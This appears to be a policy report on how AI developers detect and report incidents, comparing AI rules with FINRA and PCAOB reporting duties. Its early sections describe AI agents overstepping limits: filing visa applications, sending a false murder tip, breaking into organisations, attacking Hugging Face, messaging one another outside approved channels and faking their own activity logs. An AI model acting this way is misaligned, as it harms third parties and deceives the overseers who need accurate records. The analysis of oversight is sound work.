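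The dates of the visa applications are uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a State Department official, puts 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts all of them in 2026, one in May and 19 in August. If the official is right, Anthropic overlooked most of the applications for more than a year.

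Anthropic's model sent the false homicide tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, among other things, but not from submitting forms.

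Anthropic wrote that these events had "minimal real-world impact", while the White House task force described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". If a reporting rule depends on severity and the developer judges how severe an event is, events like these could easily go unreported.

Outsiders found other cases. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. A congressional letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, describes the worst episode, in which an agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную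 наводку по делу об убийстве* says that Transluce, an independent laboratory, recorded a failed attempt by agents, presumably linked to OpenAI, to attack the US Department of Education's website. OpenAI itself had disclosed that its agents interacted unexpectedly with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

The table gives the dates for the four cases with the fullest record. All are in 2026 unless marked.

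| Case | Happened | Developer noticed | Developer told those affected | A government heard | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; EU authorities from OpenAI, date not given | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation still not reached on 30 July | Not given | 30 July, from Anthropic |
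| Anthropic's model files visa applications | May and August (19 of the 20 possibly in August 2025) | Late September | 8 October | State Department 8 October; White House task force 9 October | 9 October, from Anthropic and the State Department |
| Anthropic's model sends a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Philadelphia police 7 October; White House by 9 October | 9 October, from Anthropic and the police |

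### Where the time went

In all four cases, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the event. The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police. The earliest break-in at the three organisations went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks, and the notices went out three days after Anthropic found it.

A stricter deadline would therefore have saved little time. If New York's 72-hour limit had covered the false tip, the police would have received the news about six days sooner, after 75 days instead of 81. California's 15-day limit would have made no difference. Better monitoring could have saved far more time. Anthropic acknowledged in its July account that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped it find the open internet connection sooner.

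In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a surprising reversal, since OpenAI had opposed the state's safety legislation in 2024. The passage Engadget quotes is about monitoring, so legislators would also have to specify what developers must report when they find an incident.

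Reporting rules would also have to define "discovery". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a message for other agents outside any approved channel on 12 May. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging such messages and using the internet without permission. On 5 July OpenAI's security team opened an incident after an outage, repaired the affected system and let the evaluations resume. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not understand how significant the messages were. The alert that finally led to Hugging Face came on 19 July.

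OpenAI could be said to have discovered the problem in late May, on 5 July, on 19 July or on 20 July. If the law had covered unauthorised internet access and its 15 days had started in late May, the deadline would have passed about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August. The earlier report would have been much more useful, since it might have prevented the attack. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise that what the internal team saw was serious, and OpenAI's own account suggests that this didn't happen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

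OpenAI brought in two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. A wider investigation might have established who knew what in May. Instead, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the weeks when it could have stopped the agents earlier.

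Members of Congress have asked Anthropic a similar question. In a follow-up letter, also published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. According to the letter, Anthropic's first response had not addressed this. Anthropic had written in its July account that neither company knew about the faulty setup until the review. That does not fully answer the question, because someone may have seen odd traffic without knowing its cause. A company that reports voluntarily can decide which questions to answer, and Anthropic was under no evident obligation to reply to the letter.

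### Were these broken promises, and did the law require a report?

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames this on Governor Gavin Newsom vetoing his earlier bill and signing a narrower one.

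Anthropic's three break-ins would probably fall below the same threshold, because no one was reported hurt. It is harder to judge whether such break-ins are reportable in the EU, because the Code of Practice's category for serious cybersecurity breaches clearly covers the theft of a developer's own model but less clearly covers a model breaking into someone else's database. OpenAI notified authorities in the EU about Hugging Face, but Anthropic did not mention notifying any government in its July account.

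OpenAI itself plans to assess the separate question of whether it broke its Preparedness Framework, the document that contains its safety commitments. On 28 July it said that, once its review was complete, it would go through the matter under the framework with two of its own bodies, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the incident, so a court may also examine the company's conduct. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

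Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, and listed the checks that it and Irregular could have made. It did not discuss whether the lapse violated its own published framework. A regulator enforcing a law like SB 53, which makes the framework binding, would need to make that comparison itself.

In February 2026, the Midas Project filed a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex that alleged a breach but no incident. OpenAI disputed the watchdog's reading of the framework. The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court under SB 53, because the law gives private parties no right to sue over non-compliance and leaves enforcement to the Attorney General (National Law Review, *Client Alert*, 2026).

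A duty to report breaches might not have produced a report in this case either, because OpenAI maintained that it had kept its promise. The duty would also need to cover serious doubts about compliance. For example, a developer might have to notify the regulator whenever it plans to rely on a disputed reading of its framework to release a model without a safeguard. The regulator could then rule on the wording before the release.

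Developers sometimes voluntarily disclose control failures. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that filters had not run on its contractors' traffic, which nobody outside the company could have discovered from its published documents. We can't tell from this one example how many similar failures other companies have found and not disclosed.

### What the record leaves out

Anthropic accounts for three of the four cases in the table. It reviewed a very large number of test runs and published what it found, so it has a longer list of known incidents than a company that did neither. The count therefore doesn't show that its models misbehave more than others. A developer with no cases on record may have had no incidents, not looked for them, or decided not to report them, and an outsider can't tell which.

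The record therefore shows that certain kinds of incidents happen and can stay hidden for months, but not how often they happen or what share of them developers disclose. The recorded delays probably understate how long incidents stay hidden, because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found.

The AI Security Institute and Transluce revealed cases that a list of developers' own announcements would have missed. They could find these cases only because the agents had acted on other people's systems and left traces there. Mission Local, drawing on METR's report, reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their own activity logs, so even the developer's records may be unreliable.

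Breaches that cause no incident are the least visible. A missed evaluation leaves no trace on computers outside the company, and a government tester who receives the model later has no reason to ask whether the company tested it before its own staff began using it. The small number of such cases in the 2026 record is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI published on 21 July. Anthropic began its review two days later and within a day had found three break-ins that had gone unnoticed, the earliest since April. It then urged other developers to run similar reviews. If OpenAI had reported only to a regulator that kept the report confidential, Anthropic might not have started looking. A confidential report to an industry body could have had the same effect as the public one if Anthropic belonged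 to that body and received the warning promptly.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading developers already had a confidential channel of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's founders gave it the task of setting up ways to share safety information when it was launched in July 2023, and its members signed an agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work with company lawyers on its scope and legal protections. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

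- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a way to trick it past its safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who might be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, for example in developing biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

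Only members of the Frontier Model Forum can take part in the arrangement. In its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, the Forum said that members had shared information in all three categories, ranging from collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols, and had used the arrangement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update leaves out how many warnings members sent, how quickly others acted on them and whether every member contributed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings without revealing their contents.

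Parts of the Hugging Face case would have fitted the agreement well. Agents that can cooperate to break into another company are clearly a capability of concern, and the software flaws they used could count as vulnerabilities. In its July account, Anthropic said OpenAI's public disclosure had prompted its review, and it did not mention the Forum. Members may also have exchanged warnings, but there is no public evidence that they did.

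OpenAI staff's failure to act on what they saw in May fits the categories less well, because it was a weakness in the company, and the agreement covers models and the people who attack or misuse them. A member could still tell the others about such a lapse, but the published terms don't require members to report their own breaches.

Hugging Face also could not have used the Forum's channel to ask whose agents had attacked it, because it was not a member. Irregular, which helped run the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, does not appear among the members either. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of frontier models. That would still leave out the testing companies and the businesses whose systems the agents enter.

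### What companies had promised to tell governments

Before 2026, developers' voluntary reports were mostly about other people's behaviour. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed eight OpenAI reports on disrupting malicious uses of its systems, such as covert influence campaigns, along with two such reports from Anthropic and one from Google. These reports help others defend against the same attackers. They also present the developer as having caught a wrongdoer, which a report of the developer's own broken commitment would not do.

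OpenAI published an explanation after it withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. The failure was already known by then, because users could see it for themselves.

The Institute looked for each company's framework for reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Companies may have had unpublished internal procedures. OpenAI, for example, told the Institute that it had plans for responding to safety incidents, with rules on when staff must escalate them. Those plans were for containing problems, and the answer the Institute quoted did not commit OpenAI to telling a government about an incident.

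Anthropic said it would inform the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic level. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with the authorities if a model reached a dangerous capability level and posed a material risk to public safety that the company had not reduced. The Institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said in a survey that it had set up contacts with government agencies and a 24-hour protocol for informing them about particular risks.

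These promises depend on what a company has learned about its model. If Anthropic had skipped the evaluation it uses to determine whether a model needs stronger protections, it would not have known that it had something to report. The promise to report works only as long as the company keeps its other promises, so outsiders can't rely on it to learn when the company breaks one of them.

The comparison is a year old and predates both SB 53 taking effect and every disclosure in the table, so it is a baseline for what developers had offered up to then. The White House accord is the main commitment they have made since.

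### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding". It commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and board reviews, but originally left much of the timing open. CNA reported that the companies met members of the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December to set dates.

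By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It should also announce by then how it will introduce controls that monitor its models' behaviour, partly so that the models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording closely matches the events of the summer. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

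The last two deadlines fall on the same day. A committee that meets on or before 31 January may therefore be reviewing standards the company has only just adopted, and will have little evidence of whether they work. Its first meeting could still be useful if members ask for a list of existing safety commitments and evidence that the company has kept each one.

The external auditor could matter more. In the invented case, only the company's staff had used the untested model, so an outsider with access to internal records would have had the best chance of discovering that it hadn't been evaluated. Whether an auditor would discover this depends on what the company hires them to examine. An auditor who checks only whether models have entered systems without permission would have no reason to look for a missed evaluation.

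The commitments that CNA describes require the company to have an auditor and a board committee, but they don't name any regulator, industry body or other developer that the company must tell about the result. If the auditor did find the gap, the board could order the evaluation and correct the procedure within a week, but a rival with the same gap would still not know about it.

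## How does finance combine an industry body with a public regulator?

In the United States, two organisations oversee broker-dealers, which are firms that buy and sell securities for customers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation, writes rules for these firms, inspects them and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can also act against firms directly. FINRA is the best-known example of a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO), and several proposals for AI would copy it. Its members must report their own serious violations even if nobody outside the firm has noticed them. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require this of developers.

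### Who makes and enforces the rules

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered securities association. FINRA is the only one (Shumaker, *FINRA Under Fire*, 2026), so a firm it expels generally has to leave the business. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, and their fees pay for most of its work.

FINRA writes the rules, but most need the SEC's approval. Rule 4530, on reporting violations, went through the usual steps. The SEC published FINRA's proposal in August 2010 and asked for comments (SEC, 2010). FINRA amended the text twice, and the SEC approved it that November, according to Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2010). The rule took effect on 1 July 2011.

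In a disciplinary case, FINRA's staff bring charges before a FINRA hearing panel. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can also investigate a firm and bring its own case under federal securities law without waiting for FINRA's proceedings. It can change FINRA's rules without FINRA's consent.

### What a firm must report

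FINRA's *4530. Reporting Requirements* covers allegations and findings that others make about a firm, as well as the firm's own findings about itself. The main duties are as follows.

| What has happened | When the firm must report |
|---|---|
| A court, regulator or professional body finds that the firm or one of its brokers broke financial rules | Within 30 calendar days of when the firm knew or should have known |
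| A customer complains in writing of theft or forgery | Same |
| A regulator brings a case against the firm or a broker, or a prosecutor brings certain criminal charges | Same |
| A customer's claim ends in a payment above $25,000 by the firm, or above $15,000 by a broker | Same |
| The firm suspends or dismisses a broker as a punishment, or fines one more than $2,500 | Within 30 calendar days |
| The firm concludes, or reasonably should have concluded, that it or a broker broke financial rules | Within 30 calendar days of that point, if the violation is serious enough |
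| Customers make written complaints of other kinds | As statistics, by the 15th of the month after each quarter |

Precise thresholds are easy to apply but easy to evade. FINRA explained in a 2011 notice that some firms had considered labelling part of a settlement as lawyers' fees to keep the rest below the reporting threshold. Firms must now count fees and interest towards the total.

Most of these duties begin when somebody outside the firm complains, sues or brings charges. But the duty to report the firm's own conclusions, in paragraph (b) of the rule, can apply when only the firm knows what happened, which is also the situation of the developer that missed its evaluation.

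### When a violation is serious enough

FINRA requires a firm to report its own violation in only two situations. The first is when the violation has, or could have, a widespread impact on the firm, its customers or the markets. The second is when it results from a "material failure" of the firm's systems, policies or practices, and involves numerous customers, multiple errors or significant amounts of money.

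This working definition of a serious breach resembles the one for AI developers, which also covers both severe risks and failed controls. FINRA's test does not require harm, since a *potential* widespread impact is enough. But a failed control is not always enough by itself, because the second situation also requires the failure to reach a certain scale.

The missed evaluation would therefore be a borderline case. It was one omission for one model and involved no customers or money, so a regulator would have to argue that a powerful model with unknown abilities could have had a widespread impact. An AI version of the test would work better with its own measures of scale, such as how long the control was not working, how many people could use the model and whether the same fault affected other models.

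The rule also covers only violations of laws, regulations and the standards of regulators and SROs. Breaking a promise in a broker's own brochure is reportable only if it also violates one of these. An AI regulator that copied the wording would need a law like California's SB 53, because otherwise a company's breach of its own safety framework might not count as a violation.

### When the 30 days begin

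California's reporting period for AI incidents starts at discovery, but FINRA's can start earlier, when the firm "reasonably should have concluded" that a violation occurred.

Under FINRA's *Rule 4530 Frequently Asked Questions*, a firm that has just learned of a possible violation does not have to report it while it is still gathering facts. FINRA later asks whether a reasonable person with the available facts would have concluded that a reportable violation had occurred. If so, the firm should have reported it. The firm must not delay its inquiry on purpose or through negligence.

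This standard would have put more pressure on OpenAI in May 2026, when an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. A regulator could have asked what a reasonable person would have concluded from that evidence, whatever OpenAI's staff understood at the time. The standard is less useful against a firm that collects hardly any evidence, although a regulator could punish it for poor supervision.

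Each firm chooses who decides whether a violation occurred. FINRA expects the firm's written procedures to name that person and explain how staff should escalate suspected violations. Senior managers may overrule a department that thinks there was a violation, provided their own view is reasonable. But a firm cannot defend itself by saying the matter was too minor to reach senior managers. An internal audit that recommends better controls does not by itself prove a reportable violation, though the firm must consider it.

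These rules leave room for honest disagreement. FINRA says it will rely on a firm's determination if it is reasonable and made in good faith. Under a similar rule, an AI company in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could decide not to report and later argue that its reading of its own framework was reasonable.

Brokers disliked the new trigger. The New York Stock Exchange already had a similar duty for its own members, but without the words "reasonably should have concluded". InvestmentNews' *New Finra reporting rule alarms B-Ds* reported that the industry's main trade association and other groups protested against those words. The SEC approved them anyway. Shortly before the rule took effect, FINRA's head of enforcement said that paragraph (b) could be a "game changer", according to LexBlog's *Rule 4530 Hasn't Gone Away* (2013). A voluntary association might have found it harder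 to impose such a rule, because its members could have left.

Reporting on time earns a firm little leniency. To get credit from FINRA for cooperation, a firm must do much more than the rule requires, for example by giving a detailed account and offering documents and witnesses. Compensating customers beyond what is usual also counts. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* reported that FINRA appeared open to outside recommendations that lawyers thought could make credit easier to get.

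No one knows how many reportable violations firms keep to themselves, but FINRA's inspections show that reporting can fail because information never reaches the people responsible for reporting it. FINRA's *Regulatory Events Reporting* describes brokers who did not tell their compliance departments about customer complaints and court judgments because they did not know they had to. Some firms also failed to check staff emails regularly.

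### From the firm to the SEC

Suppose a broker's software has overcharged 4,000 customers since a faulty update. An employee notices on 3 March. The compliance department checks the accounts and concludes on 20 March that the firm broke FINRA's rules on fair prices. The violation clearly qualifies for a report, because a system failed and many customers paid too much. The firm must report it by 19 April at the latest. If the facts were already clear on 10 March, FINRA could say that the deadline was 9 April.

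The firm files its report through FINRA's online system, under a category for internal conclusions. FINRA uses such reports to identify firms, offices and brokers that may pose a risk, and to begin investigations. Its staff could demand the firm's records and bring charges if they found, for instance, that managers had ignored an earlier warning.

The SEC might learn of the case in several ways. Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet* notes that FINRA refers investigations of fraud and insider trading to the SEC. Evidence that managers had deliberately overcharged customers could therefore lead to a referral. The SEC can also inspect FINRA's files. If FINRA punished the firm, the firm could appeal to the SEC.

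But Rule 4530 does not itself require FINRA to forward the report. If FINRA's staff underestimate the overcharging, the SEC may never look at it. This arrangement is weaker than an escalation rule, because the SEC's supervision depends on the SEC asking for the right files or somebody at FINRA recognising that a case matters.

Other brokers might have bought the same faulty software, but the rule does not oblige FINRA to warn them, either. FINRA publishes common inspection findings and examples of good practice. These can help a firm improve its procedures, but they would probably arrive too late to stop another firm overcharging its customers this month.

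### BrokerCheck and the research that it made possible

The public can look up brokers and firms on BrokerCheck, a free FINRA website. It shows a broker's work history, the examinations they have passed, any disciplinary actions, certain criminal matters and many customer disputes. The information comes mainly from registration forms that firms and regulators file. The reports that firms file under Rule 4530(b) about their own violations are not among these forms, so a customer would normally learn of such a violation only if it led to a public case or appeared in another filing.

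BrokerCheck has nevertheless allowed outsiders to examine how well the system works. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used BrokerCheck records to follow about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. Misconduct included settled customer disputes, regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had more than one. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

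About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did had found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to employ more people with similar records. These records were public and FINRA could have restricted many of these people, yet a substantial number kept working in the industry.

The study had no comparable group of unregulated advisers, so it can't show what would have happened without FINRA. Some customers settle weak claims, and some misconduct never reaches the records. But the study is good evidence that a register alone doesn't remove repeat offenders. FINRA has since introduced stricter rules for firms with a history of misconduct, some of which must set aside money for future claims.

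Advisers can also leave FINRA's jurisdiction and stay in the business. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) compared FINRA's records with those of other regulators and found that brokers with serious misconduct on their records often continued to serve customers under a different regime, such as state regulation of insurance sales. FINRA membership is compulsory only for the activities that the law assigns to it, so FINRA can bar someone from working for its members but can't stop them from selling insurance products.

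Brokers can also ask arbitrators to recommend that FINRA delete a customer's allegation from the register, and a court then has to confirm the decision. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, studied several thousand such requests and found that brokers who succeeded were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The comparison is a little unfair because the average broker has never faced a complaint, but it still suggests that many deleted allegations would have been useful to customers. FINRA tightened the procedure in October 2023, and the arbitrators' decision now generally has to be unanimous.

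### Capture and missed frauds

FINRA's critics have long suspected that a body funded by brokers will be too lenient with them. Their most damaging examples are the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, which collapsed in 2008 and 2009. Madoff's firm was a member, and he had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. Stanford used a member firm to sell billions of dollars in fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua.

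A special committee of FINRA's board investigated in 2009 and found that FINRA had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources by 2005 but had not stopped the scheme. Some staff had doubted their authority over certificates from a foreign bank. FINRA pointed out that its powers covered Madoff's brokerage and not the advisory business in which he committed the fraud, but the committee still thought that FINRA's examiners had missed chances to look more closely.

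Confusion over jurisdiction fits the evidence at least as well as capture does. The SEC, the government regulator, did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff over sixteen years and had never properly investigated his trading. A second regulator offers little protection if both miss the same signs. FINRA set up a new office to detect fraud, and it answers the charge of capture by pointing to its board, where public representatives must outnumber industry representatives.

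Others complain instead that FINRA punishes brokers too harshly and is supervised too little. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that opposes the power of federal agencies, is supporting a North Carolina broker, Frank Black, in one such case. According to the group's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), FINRA took four years to investigate Black and his firm and impose sanctions of more than $70,000. The SEC took another four to decide his appeal, and reprocessing part of the case took two more. The group also claims that SEC commissioners usually know nothing about FINRA's ongoing investigations.

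The group is arguing for one side, but slow appeals are a real weakness, because a right of appeal is much less useful to a small firm if it has to wait ten years for an answer. In October 2026, appeals judges heard a complaint by another brokerage, Lek Securities, about how long the SEC had taken to review penalties that the New York Stock Exchange had imposed in 2013. *DC Circ. Doubts SEC Delay Harmed Lek Securities* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the judges seemed unconvinced that the delay had harmed the firm.

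### The shift of power to the SEC

Congress created this system in the late 1930s, when it allowed brokers to form associations under the SEC's supervision. It has since given the SEC more control over the associations, and membership has become harder to avoid. In 1975 Congress strengthened the SEC's power over the associations' rules and let the SEC change them on its own initiative. For some years brokers could choose direct SEC regulation instead of membership, but Congress ended that option in 1983. In 2023 the SEC narrowed an exemption that had allowed some large trading firms to stay outside FINRA.

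The latest change came from a lawsuit by Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. FINRA charged Alpine in 2019 with misusing customers' assets and imposing unreasonable fees. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found against it, ordered it to repay customers more than $2.3 million and barred it permanently. Alpine appealed within FINRA, and that October it also sued, claiming that FINRA's powers were unconstitutional.

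AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that in April 2023 FINRA said Alpine had committed more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop its practices, charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, and began a faster procedure to expel it. The dispute became urgent because, under that procedure, Alpine might have had to close before the SEC had considered the case.

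In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The D.C. Circuit judges concluded in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024) that FINRA probably could not do this on its own authority. Their ruling was preliminary, and they did not question the rest of FINRA's work. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court refused to hear Alpine's further appeal in June 2025.

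FINRA then changed its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect. The new protection appears to cover firms but not individual brokers, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*.

The original disciplinary case continued separately. FINRA confirmed the expulsion in March 2025 but reduced the repayment to $802,678, according to Shumaker's *Client Alert: FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions*. Alpine Securities (2025) challenged that decision before the SEC in July. It argued, among other things, that collecting a fee that later turns out to be unreasonable is not the same as unlawfully taking a customer's money.

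On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington dismissed Alpine's constitutional lawsuit against FINRA. Alpine had mainly argued that if FINRA is really part of the government, the president should appoint its officers and it must respect the constitutional rights of those it prosecutes, but that if it is private, Congress should not have given it so much public power. Howell held that FINRA is private and that the arrangement is lawful because FINRA remains subordinate to the SEC, which can change its rules and review its penalties.

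In Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, a lawyer for brokers replied that this review is "symbolic at best" because the SEC mostly relies on the evidence that FINRA collected. His objection has some force when the broker had no fair chance to present evidence, but the SEC can send a case back to FINRA, as it did with part of Black's.

Howell left open whether firms that face FINRA penalties have a right to a jury. She ruled that Alpine would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Other cases have made the question more pressing. In June, InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reported that an appeals court had rejected firm owner Eric Smith's claim that FINRA had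 no power over him because he had never registered. The judges nevertheless expressed doubts about in-house proceedings without a jury. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban supported a request for a rehearing, which the court refused, as Bantz (2026) reported in July in *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*.

In October a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its own procedure (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*). FINRA's structure has survived, but courts could still limit its power to fine people, and an SRO for AI that Congress modelled on FINRA would then face the same limits.

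### What depends on compulsion and supervision

Much of Rule 4530 would work in a voluntary association. AI developers could agree by contract to report any breach with a potentially widespread impact, to count the reporting deadline from when they should have recognised it, and to name the executive who decides whether a breach is reportable. They could also build a public register, and none of this would require an Act of Congress.

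A voluntary association of AI developers could not easily copy FINRA's strongest penalty, expulsion, which works because a broker needs membership to do business with the public. An expelled developer could carry on training models and would no longer have to report anything to the association. Fines would have the same weakness, since a member could resign rather than pay a large one, unless it had signed a contract that a court would enforce. Compulsory membership would also stop developers with poor safety records from avoiding the reporting duty by refusing to join. The membership requirement would have to cover the dangerous activities themselves, or developers could move to a less strict regime, as some brokers have.

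The supervisor is there to restrain the industry body as well as its members. FINRA could not simply rewrite Rule 4530 when brokers objected, because it needed the SEC's approval, and it now cannot use a fast-track procedure to close a firm by itself, because the SEC reviews the decision. In a voluntary AI association, the members could narrow the definition of a serious breach after an embarrassing report, and no outsider could block the change.

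## How do accountants, lawyers and doctors report serious breaches?

Accountants, lawyers and doctors have duties to report serious failings, but they report on different people. An audit firm must tell its regulator about certain events in its own business and, in rare cases, must tell the government about a client. Lawyers and doctors are mainly expected to report colleagues. Accounting is the most useful comparison for AI, because its rules bind companies and because the profession tried self-regulation first.

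### Peer review before 2002

An auditor is an outside accountant who checks a company's accounts so that investors can rely on them. From 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's own association, ran the checks on firms that audited listed companies in the United States. Every three years another accounting firm reviewed each firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits, and the largest firms reviewed one another. Firms also had to tell an association committee within 30 days of being sued over the audit of a listed company. A Public Oversight Board monitored the programme, but the board relied on the profession for funding and could not punish anyone.

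The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. A few weeks later, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, by Deloitte. Critics pointed out that no large accounting firm had ever failed a peer review.

Deloitte's review did not cover the Enron audit, and the programme's rules let reviewers leave out audits that were the subject of a lawsuit. Deloitte's favourable opinion may therefore have been a fair description of the audits it looked at, rather than leniency towards a rival that might one day review Deloitte. If so, the rules were at fault as much as the reviewer, since they steered reviewers away from the audits that most needed checking.

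The Public Oversight Board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002, after the head of the SEC proposed a replacement without consulting it. In June the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to a fraud larger than Enron's. Congress created a new regulator to prevent another such scandal, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*.

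### What the PCAOB changed

That regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that the U.S. Congress created in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* and the SEC supervises. It resembles a self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA, except that the firms it oversees are not its members. The SEC appoints its five board members. Only two may be accountants, and none may work for an audit firm while serving. Most of its money comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers.

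A firm cannot legally audit a listed company without registering with the PCAOB. To register, it has to agree to hand over documents and give testimony on request, and it can lose its registration if it refuses. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors choose which audits to look at, and the Act explicitly allows them to choose audits that are in litigation. The PCAOB can fine a firm up to $2 million for a violation, or up to $15 million if the violation was intentional, reckless or part of a pattern of negligence, before adjusting for inflation.

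Unlike FINRA's reporting rule, the Act also requires escalation. The PCAOB must notify the SEC of any pending investigation that involves a possible violation of securities law, and send the SEC a report of every inspection.

Firms must report some events without waiting for an inspector. The PCAOB's *Form 3 Reportable Events* lists them, and a firm has 30 days to file a special report after any of them occurs. They include:

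- a criminal case against the firm, or against certain of its partners and managers;
- a disciplinary or civil case that a government body brings over the firm's professional work;
- the loss of a licence to practise in some jurisdiction;
- the withdrawal of an audit report, if the client has failed to tell the SEC about it as it should have.

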